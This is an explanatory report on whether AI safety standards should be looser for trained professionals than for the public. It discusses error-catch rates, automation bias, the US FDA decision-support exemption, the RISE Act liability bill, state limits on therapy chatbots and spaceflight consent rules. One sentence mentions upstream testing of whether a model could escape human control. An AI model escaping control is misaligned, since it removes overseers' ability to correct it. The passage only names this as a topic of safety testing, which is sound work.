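# AI safety standards for trained operators and for the untrained public

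## Who uses an AI system, who is exposed to it, and what a safety standard contains

AI safety standards are the rules and tests that developers, buyers and regulators apply to an AI system before and during its use. It is an open question whether a system that only trained people use should meet different standards from one that anyone can open on a phone. Other technologies offer precedents for such a difference. Pharmacists handle drugs that a supermarket may not sell, and an airliner needs a licensed pilot. These precedents fit AI awkwardly because the same model may be used in both a hospital's software and a free public chatbot, and the person who types a question is often not the person harmed by a wrong answer.

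ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society, so what counts as safe depends partly on the setting. The guide adds that an employer can often limit risk with training, procedures and protective equipment, but that this may not happen in a home. The argument for separate standards for trained operators and the public starts from this difference.

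### Operators, subjects and bystanders

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to recommend drug doses. A pharmacist enters the patient's details, reads the recommendation and decides what to dispense. The pharmacist is the operator, the person who uses or supervises the system. The patient is the subject, someone the operator uses it on or for. If the assistant recommends too much of a sedative, the patient might later hit a cyclist while driving. The cyclist is a bystander, someone who neither operates the system nor receives a service from it. Anyone harmed by a failure or misuse of the system is a risk bearer, whatever their role.

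When a patient uses the same assistant at home, the operator and the subject are the same person, usually one with no training. People already use general chatbots this way. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites the case of a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism, or bromide poisoning, after following advice on how to eat less salt.

In a third setting, a carer uses the assistant to decide doses for someone else, such as a father with dementia or a feverish child. The carer has no more training than the patient at home, but the risk falls on another person, as it does in the hospital. A rule that distinguishes only between professionals and the public would treat the carer and the self-dosing patient alike, even though the carer's mistakes can harm someone who may have had no say in using the assistant.

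Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, made a similar division in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course lists his four groups of victims: operators and other workers on the site, users without control such as a ship's passengers, innocent bystanders such as people under a crashing airliner, and fetuses and future generations. Later groups on the list have less choice about the risk. Passengers accept some of it more or less voluntarily, people near an airport cannot reasonably all live elsewhere, and future generations bear a burden with no benefit.

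Researchers have given rather little attention to the people exposed to AI systems, at least in pharmacy. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of the literature on pharmacy practice, found that only 265 of 1,733 papers discussed risks to patients. Only 84 gave them more than a few words or sentences, and the risks were theoretical, not recorded injuries.

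### What expertise might contribute

Someone who wants an easier standard for professionals could be relying on any of four different things.

Most obviously, professionals notice errors. The catch rate is the share of a system's errors that its operator notices and corrects. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of the smaller ones and 55% of the largest. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely revised their own ratings afterwards, so the experiment shows how often experts notice a bad output but shows little about whether noticing it changes what happens next.

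Professionals may also know what a tool cannot do. Staying within those limits is a different skill from catching the tool's errors, because an answer can look normal even when the tool lacked information it needed. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a system for pharmacists that reads each prescription without access to the patient's earlier medicines, allergies, or kidney and liver function. A pharmacist who knows this can look up the kidney results before accepting a dose. A patient at home has no particular reason to suspect that this information is missing.

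Training can also help people understand a warning well enough to consent to the risk it describes. Informed consent requires a competent person who has been told about the risk, understands it and agrees freely. A pharmacist who understands the risk can therefore agree to it only for themselves, not for the patient. Warnings aimed directly at laypeople are an uncertain substitute for training. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that disclaimers on chatbot advice had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. ISO/IEC rank information for users below safe design and protective devices, and do not allow it to replace either.

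Lastly, a professional is answerable for mistakes. *Assessment of Pitfalls in an AI-Based Pill-Counting Application* discusses a free app that counts tablets by image recognition, and notes that in Japan the ultimate responsibility rests with pharmacists. This accountability gives the professional a reason to check for mistakes and gives an injured patient someone to seek redress from, but it does not make mistakes easier to see.

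These four do not always occur together. A pharmacist at the end of a double shift is fully accountable but may catch few errors. Someone who has managed their own kidney disease for twenty years may know exactly where a dosing tool goes wrong for them, though they hold no licence that could be revoked.

### What a standard contains

"A lower standard for experts" is similarly ambiguous, because a standard has several parts that can be changed independently. The safety bar is the highest level of risk at which a regulator or other decision-maker allows deployment. The evidence bar is the testing that a developer must do to show that the system meets the safety bar. Access conditions determine who may use the system. They can require a professional licence, a hospital login, or a place in a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users a model that the public cannot get. Liability determines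 who pays or answers for harm.

The evidence a safety standard requires can greatly change how many AI systems pass it. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested 72 combinations of six document tasks from financial services, four families of AI models and three tool set-ups. When one correct run on one case was enough to pass, 57 passed. Ahuja then required 99% accuracy over every case and repeat, identical answers to identical inputs, citations that appear in the source, and confidence scores that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Of the same 72 combinations, 32 passed. The thresholds are one practitioner's choice, as Ahuja acknowledges.

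In Ahuja's figures, reviewing about half of a tool's output was usually enough to keep the remaining errors under 1% if the tool cited sources and stated its confidence. When a tool gave no confidence score, a reviewer had no basis for checking less than all of its output. The evidence bar can require developers to supply the sources and confidence scores that trained operators need for checking.

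An expert-user exemption is a rule that lowers the safety bar or the evidence bar because the operator is trained or licensed. Restricting a tool to hospitals is not by itself an exemption, since both bars can stay the same. A regulator can also let a hospital tool make more errors than a public one without lowering the safety bar. The patient's risk may be the same if pharmacists correct enough of the extra errors, and whether they do can be calculated.

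### Calculating expected harm

The basic calculation has four factors:

expected harm = uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × severity

It follows the usual definition of risk. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the British government's product safety office, defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it causes harm. ISO/IEC include the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm in that likelihood, so the catch rate is part of the likelihood too.

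The numbers in this example are invented. The dosing assistant errs in 2% of its answers. A professional catches 80% of the errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 0.4% of all answers (0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004). A layperson catches 20%, which leaves them in 1.6% (0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016). For the patient at home to have the same 0.4% risk per answer as the patient in hospital, the public version must err in only 0.5% of its answers (0.005 × 0.80 = 0.004), a quarter of the original error rate.

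That comparison is per answer, but total harm also depends on the number of uses, which will probably be far higher for a public tool. If the public tool had ten times as many uses, its error rate would have to be 0.05% for total harm to be equal. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. Total harm may not be the right measure, since more uses also bring more benefit. A patient cares about the risk of one answer, while a health ministry has reason to care about total harm as well.

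A gap of 80% against 20% may not be realistic, so it has to be measured for each tool. Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people fifteen chatbot answers about common complaints, five of them inaccurate. Depending on the scenario, between 42% and 77% of participants disagreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate. The researchers labelled the answers themselves, without a clinician, and participants were judging hypothetical cases. The participants' results aren't comparable with those of the experts in *EduPanel*, who did a quite different task. But if a professional caught 44% of a dosing tool's errors and a layperson 42%, uncaught errors would make up 1.12% and 1.16% of answers respectively, and there would be little argument left for two error rates.

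The same survey shows a weakness in the formula. Participants did worst on inaccurate advice about chest pain and about headache with disturbed vision, and best on heartburn. Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if people miss serious errors no more often than minor ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a tool's errors have severity 1 and the operator always catches them, while the other half have severity 9 and the operator never does. Multiplying the average miss rate of 50% by the average severity of 5 gives 2.5 units of harm per error, but the true figure is 4.5. The formula also leaves out the harm done when an operator rejects a correct answer.

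The catch rate may also fall as the tool improves. Errors become rarer, and *Flow-by-Flow* points out that human inspectors are disproportionately bad at finding rare things. People may also try less hard, which is one route to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a person who can either follow the machine without effort or work to be sure of the right answer. As the machine becomes more accurate, following it seems good enough more often, so the combined accuracy of person and machine can drop before it rises again. In the accompanying experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, and those with the better AI judged less accurately than those with the worse one.

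In the invented example, halving the tool's error rate to 1% would not reduce the number of errors the professional misses if the catch rate fell from 80% to 60%. Missed errors would still make up 0.4% of answers. If the catch rate fell to 50%, they would make up 0.5%, so the more accurate tool would be more dangerous.

Pharmacists do not always stop paying attention in this way. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eyes of 30 pharmacists who were comparing pictures of pills, and found that they looked longer at the pictures when the AI's advice was wrong. But the researchers had lowered the AI's accuracy from about 98% to 79% to get enough errors to study, so the experiment could not test whether pharmacists would stay as alert with the more accurate version.

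All of this concerns accidents. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* separates unintentional harm, such as system failures and failed oversight, from intentional harm, which includes misuse and attacks. The formula does not apply to misuse, because an operator who wants to cause harm will not correct a harmful answer. Expertise may even increase the risk, since a poisoner with a pharmacology degree can ask the dosing assistant better questions and correct its mistakes in ways that make harm more likely.

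### Crawford's four levels of safety

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, offered a simpler scheme. Crawford (2023) argued in *What does it mean for AI to be “safe”?* that people talk past each other about AI because they have different degrees of safety in mind. The version titled *Levels of safety for AI and other technologies* sets out four such degrees.

| Level | How safe the technology is | Who may generally use it | Examples |
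| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nobody can use it safely | Nobody | The most harmful drugs, the most destructive weapons |
| 2 | Safe only with great care | Trained professionals | Running a power plant, flying an airliner, prescribing drugs |
| 3 | Safe unless someone is reckless or malicious | Anyone, perhaps with a basic licence | Driving a car, taking prescription drugs |
| 4 | Nobody can do serious harm with it | Anyone, with no special measures | Anything a passenger may take onto a plane |

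On this scale, "AI is safe" and "AI is dangerous" can both be true. At level 2 or 3, careful professionals avoid the known pitfalls, but a malicious user can still do a lot of damage. Prescription drugs appear at two levels because prescribing them and taking them are different activities with different operators.

Crawford calls the scale oversimplified and warns that accidents and deliberate misuse may require separate scales. For example, making the dosing assistant more accurate moves it towards level 4 for accidents, but also makes it more useful to the poisoner. The scale also ranks technologies by how much care the user must take, without recording who gets hurt if the user takes too little. A power plant and an airliner are both at level 2, though the plant endangers a town and the airliner mainly endangers its passengers. Crawford also treats safety as a property of a technology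 together with the laws and customs around it.

### Judging a model and judging its use

Engineers have long assessed a system's safety in the particular place where it is used, while much of the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, examines what a model can do in general. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the first approach downstream and the second upstream. Downstream work starts from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and traces the faults that could cause it. The worse the consequences, the more rigorous the evidence has to be. Upstream work examines, for instance, whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a bioweapon.

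The safeguards an AI system needs depend on where it is used. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home touches frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the main safeguard may be a way to disable the robot before they come near.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. Safety also depends on the user's circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to rate the safety of health and financial advice from three of that year's leading models on a seven-point scale. The advice scored about 5 ("safe") when the rater knew nothing about the user, and about 3 ("somewhat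 unsafe") when it knew the user was highly vulnerable. The researchers had not validated the rater against human judges on a large scale, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

An exemption for expert users only makes sense as a downstream argument, one about how the model is used, because an operator's training does not change the model itself. Such an argument needs a known setting, and a general-purpose model is used in many. McDermid and colleagues report from experience with electric-car motors that analysing a component for every possible use is harder than analysing one actual design. A hospital can make a safety case for its dosing assistant with its own pharmacists and patients, but nobody can make that case for the underlying model everywhere people will use it.

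Upstream testing is still necessary for that reason, and because some dangers do not depend on the setting. For example, thieves who copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can use it outside every setting for which anyone tested it. McDermid and colleagues would divide the work accordingly, with regulators of shipping, medicine and other fields judging uses in their own domains, and national AI regulators looking at direct uses of general models and at risks that cut across domains.

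## The case for a lower bar when a trained professional checks the output

The simplest argument for a lower bar is that a licensed professional checks the AI system's output before it affects the patient or client. People who hold this view expect the professional to catch errors, to use information about the patient that the software lacks, and to be accountable for the result. If they are right, a regulator can check less before a product goes on sale, and useful tools arrive sooner.

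One supporter is Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), he argued that AI tools should not need review before sale if they add to the information a clinician has and leave diagnosis and treatment decisions to the clinician. Part of his concern is that, by his account, many makers of electronic medical records left out analytical features to avoid costly regulation. Under his proposal, developers would still have to meet FDA criteria for design and validation, and the agency would then use evidence from hospitals and clinics to verify that the tools improve decisions.

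The law professor Barbara Evans makes a constitutional version of the argument, summarized in a post on a legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*. Evans distinguishes software that doctors consult from consumer health apps because a trained professional considers the output and decides what to tell the patient. States already license and discipline doctors, and doctors as a profession have a right to decide which sources of evidence to consult. Evans therefore argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how far the FDA can control the software they use. This would support a doctor's freedom to use a tool, but it is not evidence that doctors notice when the tool is wrong.

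Delaying a useful tool can harm patients. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a dosing assistant would prevent 20 serious medication errors a month and cause 4, a net gain of 16. A ten-month review would halve the errors it causes and raise the net gain to 18. Patients would forgo a net 160 prevented errors during the review and gain two a month afterward, so making up the loss would take 80 months. But before the review, nobody may know whether the tool causes 4 errors a month or 40. If it causes 40, the delay protects patients. Lighter review relies partly on professionals to find out quickly how many errors the tool causes.

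### The US exemption for clinical decision support

US law already contains an exemption of this kind. Clinical decision support software gives information or recommendations about a patient's care, such as a warning that two drugs interact. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA does not review software that falls outside the definition. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

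1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

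FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The current version, dated January 29, makes a minor correction to the January 6 version.

None of the criteria sets a maximum error rate. The severity of the illness also matters little, since a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist can qualify. But Congress allowed the health secretary to return a software function to device regulation, after a public comment period, if the secretary finds it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

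### The same advice to a clinician and to a patient

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software identifies which class of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to help a patient most and lists the available products. The software is exempt when its user is a health care professional who can review its reasoning. If the developer offers the same list to patients, the FDA classifies the software function as a device, as it does all decision support for patients and caregivers, even though patients can buy any drug on the list without consulting anyone.

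A device can still reach untrained users, as home pregnancy tests do, but its developer may first have to satisfy the FDA. The agency also chooses not to enforce device rules for some low-risk software, including some that patients use. Covington, a law firm, notes that the FDA's early drafts would have extended this policy to certain decision support software for consumers, but that the agency left the extension out of its 2022 guidance and did not restore it in 2026.

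The dividing line is a licence or similar credential. The FDA counts as a health care professional anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to give care, including pharmacists, social workers and technologists as well as physicians. Among users of the dosing assistant, the pharmacist therefore counts as a professional, but carers and self-dosing patients do not, even a patient who has managed their own kidney disease for twenty years. The definition makes no distinction between a family doctor and a kidney specialist, though the specialist is probably much better at spotting a bad dose for failing kidneys.

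Some software counts as a medical device even when a professional uses it. The FDA's examples of devices include software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from their food, blood sugar and planned exercise. It counts as a device because it advises a patient and because the decision is time-critical. If a nurse used it instead, it would still be a device for the second reason.

### Limits on what a clinician can check

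The exemption excludes software that analyses images and signals, even if a specialist reads the result. For example, a tool may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, but it becomes a device if it analyses the scan itself. Similarly, the exemption can cover software that uses a single laboratory glucose result, which counts as medical information, but not software that analyses a continuous glucose monitor's readings, which count as a pattern. The FDA bases this limit on the wording of the Act and notes that it has regulated such products for many years. The limit fits poorly with the idea of professional checking, because a radiologist looking at the same scan may be well placed to check a tool that outlines a suspected tumour.

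A lower bar is harder to justify when the professional has little time to check the output. The FDA treats software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician as a device, because a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. The FDA also argues that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. Its guidance cites one conference paper from 2004 for this claim.

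In a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy had already asked the FDA what evidence on automation bias it had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. Al-Faruque (2023) reported in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* that an industry coalition had petitioned the agency to withdraw the 2022 guidance, arguing that the FDA had exceeded its authority and that discouraging new software would harm patients. Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters judged less accurately with a better AI suggests that the FDA's worry is reasonable. But the recruiters were not treating patients or handling clinical emergencies, so the finding cannot settle how large the effect is in a hospital.

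The most demanding requirement for developers is that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, name the inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the patient. The agency describes a mammography tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It suggests follow-up options to trained users who have plenty of time. It is still a device because its developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables that drove each recommendation, though a less accurate tool could pass if its developer explained it better.

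All of this gives clinicians an opportunity to catch errors, but it does not show that they catch them. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask them to measure how often clinicians catch errors. Gottlieb cites a study in which a chatbot reasoned better than physicians but did not significantly improve their decisions when they used it. Gottlieb attributes this partly to the chatbot being separate from the patient's record.

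### When there is only one appropriate option

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the Act as requiring a list of options. With a list, the clinician at least has to choose. But if only one drug was suitable, a developer had to add inferior alternatives or have its product regulated as a device.

Since January 2026 the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. For example, a tool may recommend a specific antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The tool loses this protection if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

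Covington notes that the FDA changed its enforcement policy but not its interpretation of the Act. Software that gives a single answer still fails the criteria as the agency reads them, so later FDA leadership could enforce the rules again without waiting for Congress. The agency also has not defined "clinically appropriate", which matters for checking because the software may be wrong that there is only one option. A doctor who sees one antibiotic, rather than three to compare, has to think of the missing alternative unprompted.

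### Changing one feature at a time

Another tool on the FDA's list predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone linked to heart failure. A clinician considers the prediction. The table shows what happens when a developer changes only one thing. The changes to the time horizon and the genetic data come from the FDA, and the others follow from its general rules.

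| Change | FDA's position | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Does not enforce device rules | A clinician gets one appropriate output and can review its basis |
| Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Device under active oversight | The clinician may have no time to review it |
| Adds genetic variants with no established relevance | Device under active oversight | The input lacks accepted medical support |
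| Analyses the waveform from a heart monitor | Device | The waveform is a pattern, not a single result |
| Conceals which inputs it used | Device | The clinician cannot review the basis |
| Gives the prediction to the patient | Device, though other policies may exempt low-risk tools | The user is not a health care professional |

Doubling the tool's error rate would not move it to another row, as long as the developer disclosed the test results. The FDA expects the clinician to read those results and decide whether the tool is good enough for their patients. For tools that qualify, the hospital or the individual doctor decides what error rate is acceptable, rather than the regulator.

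### Generative AI and the exemption

Commentators disagree about how much the 2026 guidance changed for generative AI, which writes free text. Morgan (2026), in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, warned that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. Lawyers at Covington saw no fundamental deregulation, and observed that the guidance does not address AI directly and that nobody knows how a medical chatbot for clinicians would meet the criteria. Both could be right about different products. A tool that matches a patient to a published guideline and displays the match can probably meet the criteria. Meeting them will be harder for a chatbot that answers any question, because it is harder to show how it reached each answer and because a routine conversation can become urgent.

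The usual route to market has also produced little evidence about generative tools. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device then on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for advice in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. It proposes rating risk on one scale for how independently the software acts and another for how much harm a wrong output would do. The severity of harm would then count for much more than it does in the Cures Act criteria. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether tools for patients are riskier because patients may be less able to judge an answer's reliability. The agency raises a similar question about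 generalists using tools in place of specialists, which would mean considering what users know as well as whether they are licensed.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Gottlieb's proposal is similar, but the FDA is asking about devices, whereas Gottlieb wants many tools not to be classified as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency does not say which generative functions count as devices.

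Business groups have argued against delay. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but warns that a badly calibrated framework, whether too strict or too loose, could keep useful tools from patients. The Chamber's members include device makers and model developers, who would save money if review were lighter, and health systems, which would have to deal with the results.

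### Who answers for a mistake

US courts divided responsibility between manufacturers and professionals long before AI. A manufacturer normally has to warn users about its product's dangers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker of prescription drugs or devices can usually meet this duty by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctor knows the patient and can judge whether a general risk matters for that patient. The doctrine does not protect a company that hid a risk from doctors or sold a contaminated batch.

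The sophisticated user doctrine applies when users know of a danger, or should know of it from their training. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician sued a manufacturer for failing to warn that heating a refrigerant could produce a toxic gas. The California Supreme Court sided with the manufacturer because technicians with that training could be expected to know of the danger. The technician who claimed injury was himself the trained user, unlike a patient harmed by a pharmacist's software.

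Both doctrines suit dangers that someone can describe in advance. A drug label can list a side effect, and the doctor can watch for it. The developer of the dosing assistant can warn that 2% of its answers are wrong, but the pharmacist needs to know which ones. Training doesn't help much with a fault that last week's update introduced and the developer hasn't found yet.

### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a bill known as the RISE Act or S. 2081, would go further than either doctrine. It would protect developers from civil lawsuits over an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The term covers people with specialized training and a licence, such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, who owe their clients a duty of care. The two older doctrines mainly concern warnings, whereas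 the RISE Act would cover the errors themselves, including failure at a task that the product expressly or implicitly presents as within its abilities.

To qualify for this immunity, the developer must publish a model card before deployment, which describes the training data, tests, performance, intended uses and limitations. It must also publish the model specification, the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts and any guiding document used in training. It can redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.

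Immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work could go ahead under state law. The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. Under the bill's text, a developer who missed this deadline would lose immunity only if the missing update caused harm. VentureBeat (2025) reported the loss of immunity without this condition.

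Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the bill on June 12, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. PolicySoup's legislative tracking page, *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, lists it as still in committee. The bill was written to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

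The main objection is that the bill puts the burden on people who cannot inspect a model. A pharmacist can look up a drug's trials but cannot examine the billions of numbers that produced a dose. Health care provider groups made a related complaint to the FDA in October 2026, arguing that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Providers have an interest in avoiding liability, as developers do, but the providers seem to be right that developers have the better information.

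Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that her bill creates blanket immunity and says that disclosure would give professionals the information they lack to make informed choices about their tools (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Her office argues that current law exposes developers to lawsuits even when trained people use their products responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment. The bill leaves in place professionals' existing duty to check what they pass on to clients.

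Disclosure answers part of the objection. A hospital can learn from a model card that a product performs badly for children and keep it out of the children's ward, but a pharmacist cannot use the card to check whether today's dose for a particular child is wrong. The FDA's conditions for exempt software help more with that check, since they call for the inputs and reasoning behind each recommendation. A developer could qualify for immunity under the RISE Act without supplying either.

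Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill, with three reservations about disclosure described by VentureBeat. A company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, perhaps for the riskiest systems. Thirty days could be too long in a crisis. Companies might also redact too much, so Kokotajlo would make them explain why each redaction serves the public interest.

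A harder problem arises when nobody has been careless. Suppose the dosing assistant recommends a harmful dose that any competent pharmacist would have accepted. The patient probably cannot win a negligence claim against the pharmacist, and under the RISE Act could not sue the developer. A cyclist hit by the sedated patient would be in the same position. The bill's definition of a learned professional includes using independent judgment with tools, so courts might deny the developer immunity if a pharmacist it does not know approved every dose without looking, but the text does not settle this.

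### AI in therapy

Some states have used professional licensing to restrict AI rather than to relax the rules for it. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and for support such as preparing notes, but they must get the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

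Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, which took effect in July 2025, bars companies from offering AI that they have programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Companies also may not claim that their AI can provide such care. Therapists can use AI for administrative tasks but must check its work.

These laws are stricter than the FDA's approach. The FDA treats software that advises patients as a device, and a developer can try to show that the device is safe and effective. The Illinois rule depends on who conducts the therapy, regardless of how well the software performs. It also restricts licensed therapists, because a therapist who lets a chatbot talk to a client cannot correct a sentence before the client reads it. The burden falls on people who cannot find or afford a therapist, for whom the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all.

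Other states have allowed more. A 2025 Utah law permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the advice.

Experts at an FDA advisory meeting on mental health AI in November 2025 wanted the agency to separate devices sold directly to consumers from prescription devices with clinical oversight, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI*. A therapist who prescribes a chatbot can judge whether it suits the client and check on the client's progress. But the client may use it at two in the morning, and the therapist will see a harmful reply only after the client has read it, if at all.

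## The case for letting the bar follow consent: aviation, spaceflight and radiation work

Another argument for separate standards is that people who understand a risk and choose it may accept more of it than others may impose on them. On this view, training matters mainly because trained people know what they are agreeing to, rather than because they catch errors. A test pilot may fly an aircraft that no airline could sell tickets for, even if an airline captain could land it just as well.

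For the dosing assistant, a standard based on consent gives nearly the opposite result to the US exemption for clinical decision support. The pharmacist's training justifies no extra risk, because the pharmacist cannot consent for the patient. A patient with twenty years' experience of their own kidney disease has the best claim to a less reliable version, but the FDA regulates the version for patients. Even a well-informed carer has no such claim, because the risk falls on someone else.

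Regulators of spaceflight, aircraft and radiation already let some people face more risk than others. Their reasons only partly match the consent view.

### Passengers on a commercial spaceflight

US commercial spaceflight relies on consent more openly than almost any other industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private launches but does not certify spacecraft as safe for the people inside. In 2004 Congress barred the agency for eight years from writing most safety rules for occupants, so that the young industry could develop with less regulation. Congress has extended the ban several times, and it now runs until January 1, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). During the ban, the FAA can still prohibit a design or practice that has caused a serious injury or death, or contributed to an event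 that posed a high risk of one.

Companies have to disclose the risks instead. The federal regulation *Human Space Flight Requirements* (eCFR, 2006) requires a company to tell each participant in writing about every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them. The company must also say that there are unknown hazards and that the government has not certified the vehicle. It must give the safety record of its own vehicle and of human spaceflight in general, including the number of deaths. After a chance to ask questions, the participant signs and dates a consent form that names the vehicle and states that they understand the risk and are aboard voluntarily.

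The company has to explain all this so that someone with no specialized education or training can readily understand it. Under US law, a plain explanation is therefore enough for a choice that may be fatal, which counts against the idea that people need training before they can choose a high risk. But a rocket flight may be an easy case, since anyone can picture the worst outcome.

The regulations require crew members to train for their roles "so that the vehicle will not harm the public". A pilot must practise directing the vehicle away from people on the ground in case the crew abandons it. The company must tell crew members in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle, but the FAA's rules do not require them to sign the consent that participants give to cover their own risk.

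Some protections for the people on board apply even when they consent to the risk. The company must keep the cabin's air fit to breathe, give the crew a way to put out a fire, and test the vehicle in flight before it carries participants. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* reports that, as of May 2025, no participant, government astronaut or member of the public had died because of a commercial human spaceflight mission, but a crew member died in a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. Too few people have flown for this record to show how safe the vehicles are.

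Supporters of the ban see consent as a way for the industry to learn. The Alliance for Space Development, an advocacy group, argues in *Learning Period and Informed Consent* that vehicles will become safer through thousands of flights with fully informed participants, and that regulators should prohibit practices only after flight data show they are unsafe. In its *Primary Objectives*, the group asks Congress to extend the ban for at least eight more years and keep the consent regime indefinitely.

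Critics reply that the industry has been slow to use the time. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2023 RAND Corporation review found that significant work remained on voluntary industry standards and recommended letting the ban expire. The FAA told Congress the same year that it and the industry were ready for a new framework. In April 2025, a committee the FAA had set up to gather the industry's views disagreed, seeing no urgent need for one while the industry was still at an early stage. By January 2028, the original eight-year allowance will have lasted about 23 years. If AI were given a temporary exemption on the same grounds, there would probably be pressure to extend it.

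### People on the ground

Launch companies have much less freedom over the risk to people outside the vehicle. eCFR's *Safety criteria* gives the limits in force as of August 2026. For each launch, the chance of serious injury or death may not exceed 1 in a million for any member of the public. The expected number of casualties among the whole public may not exceed 1 per 10,000 launches.

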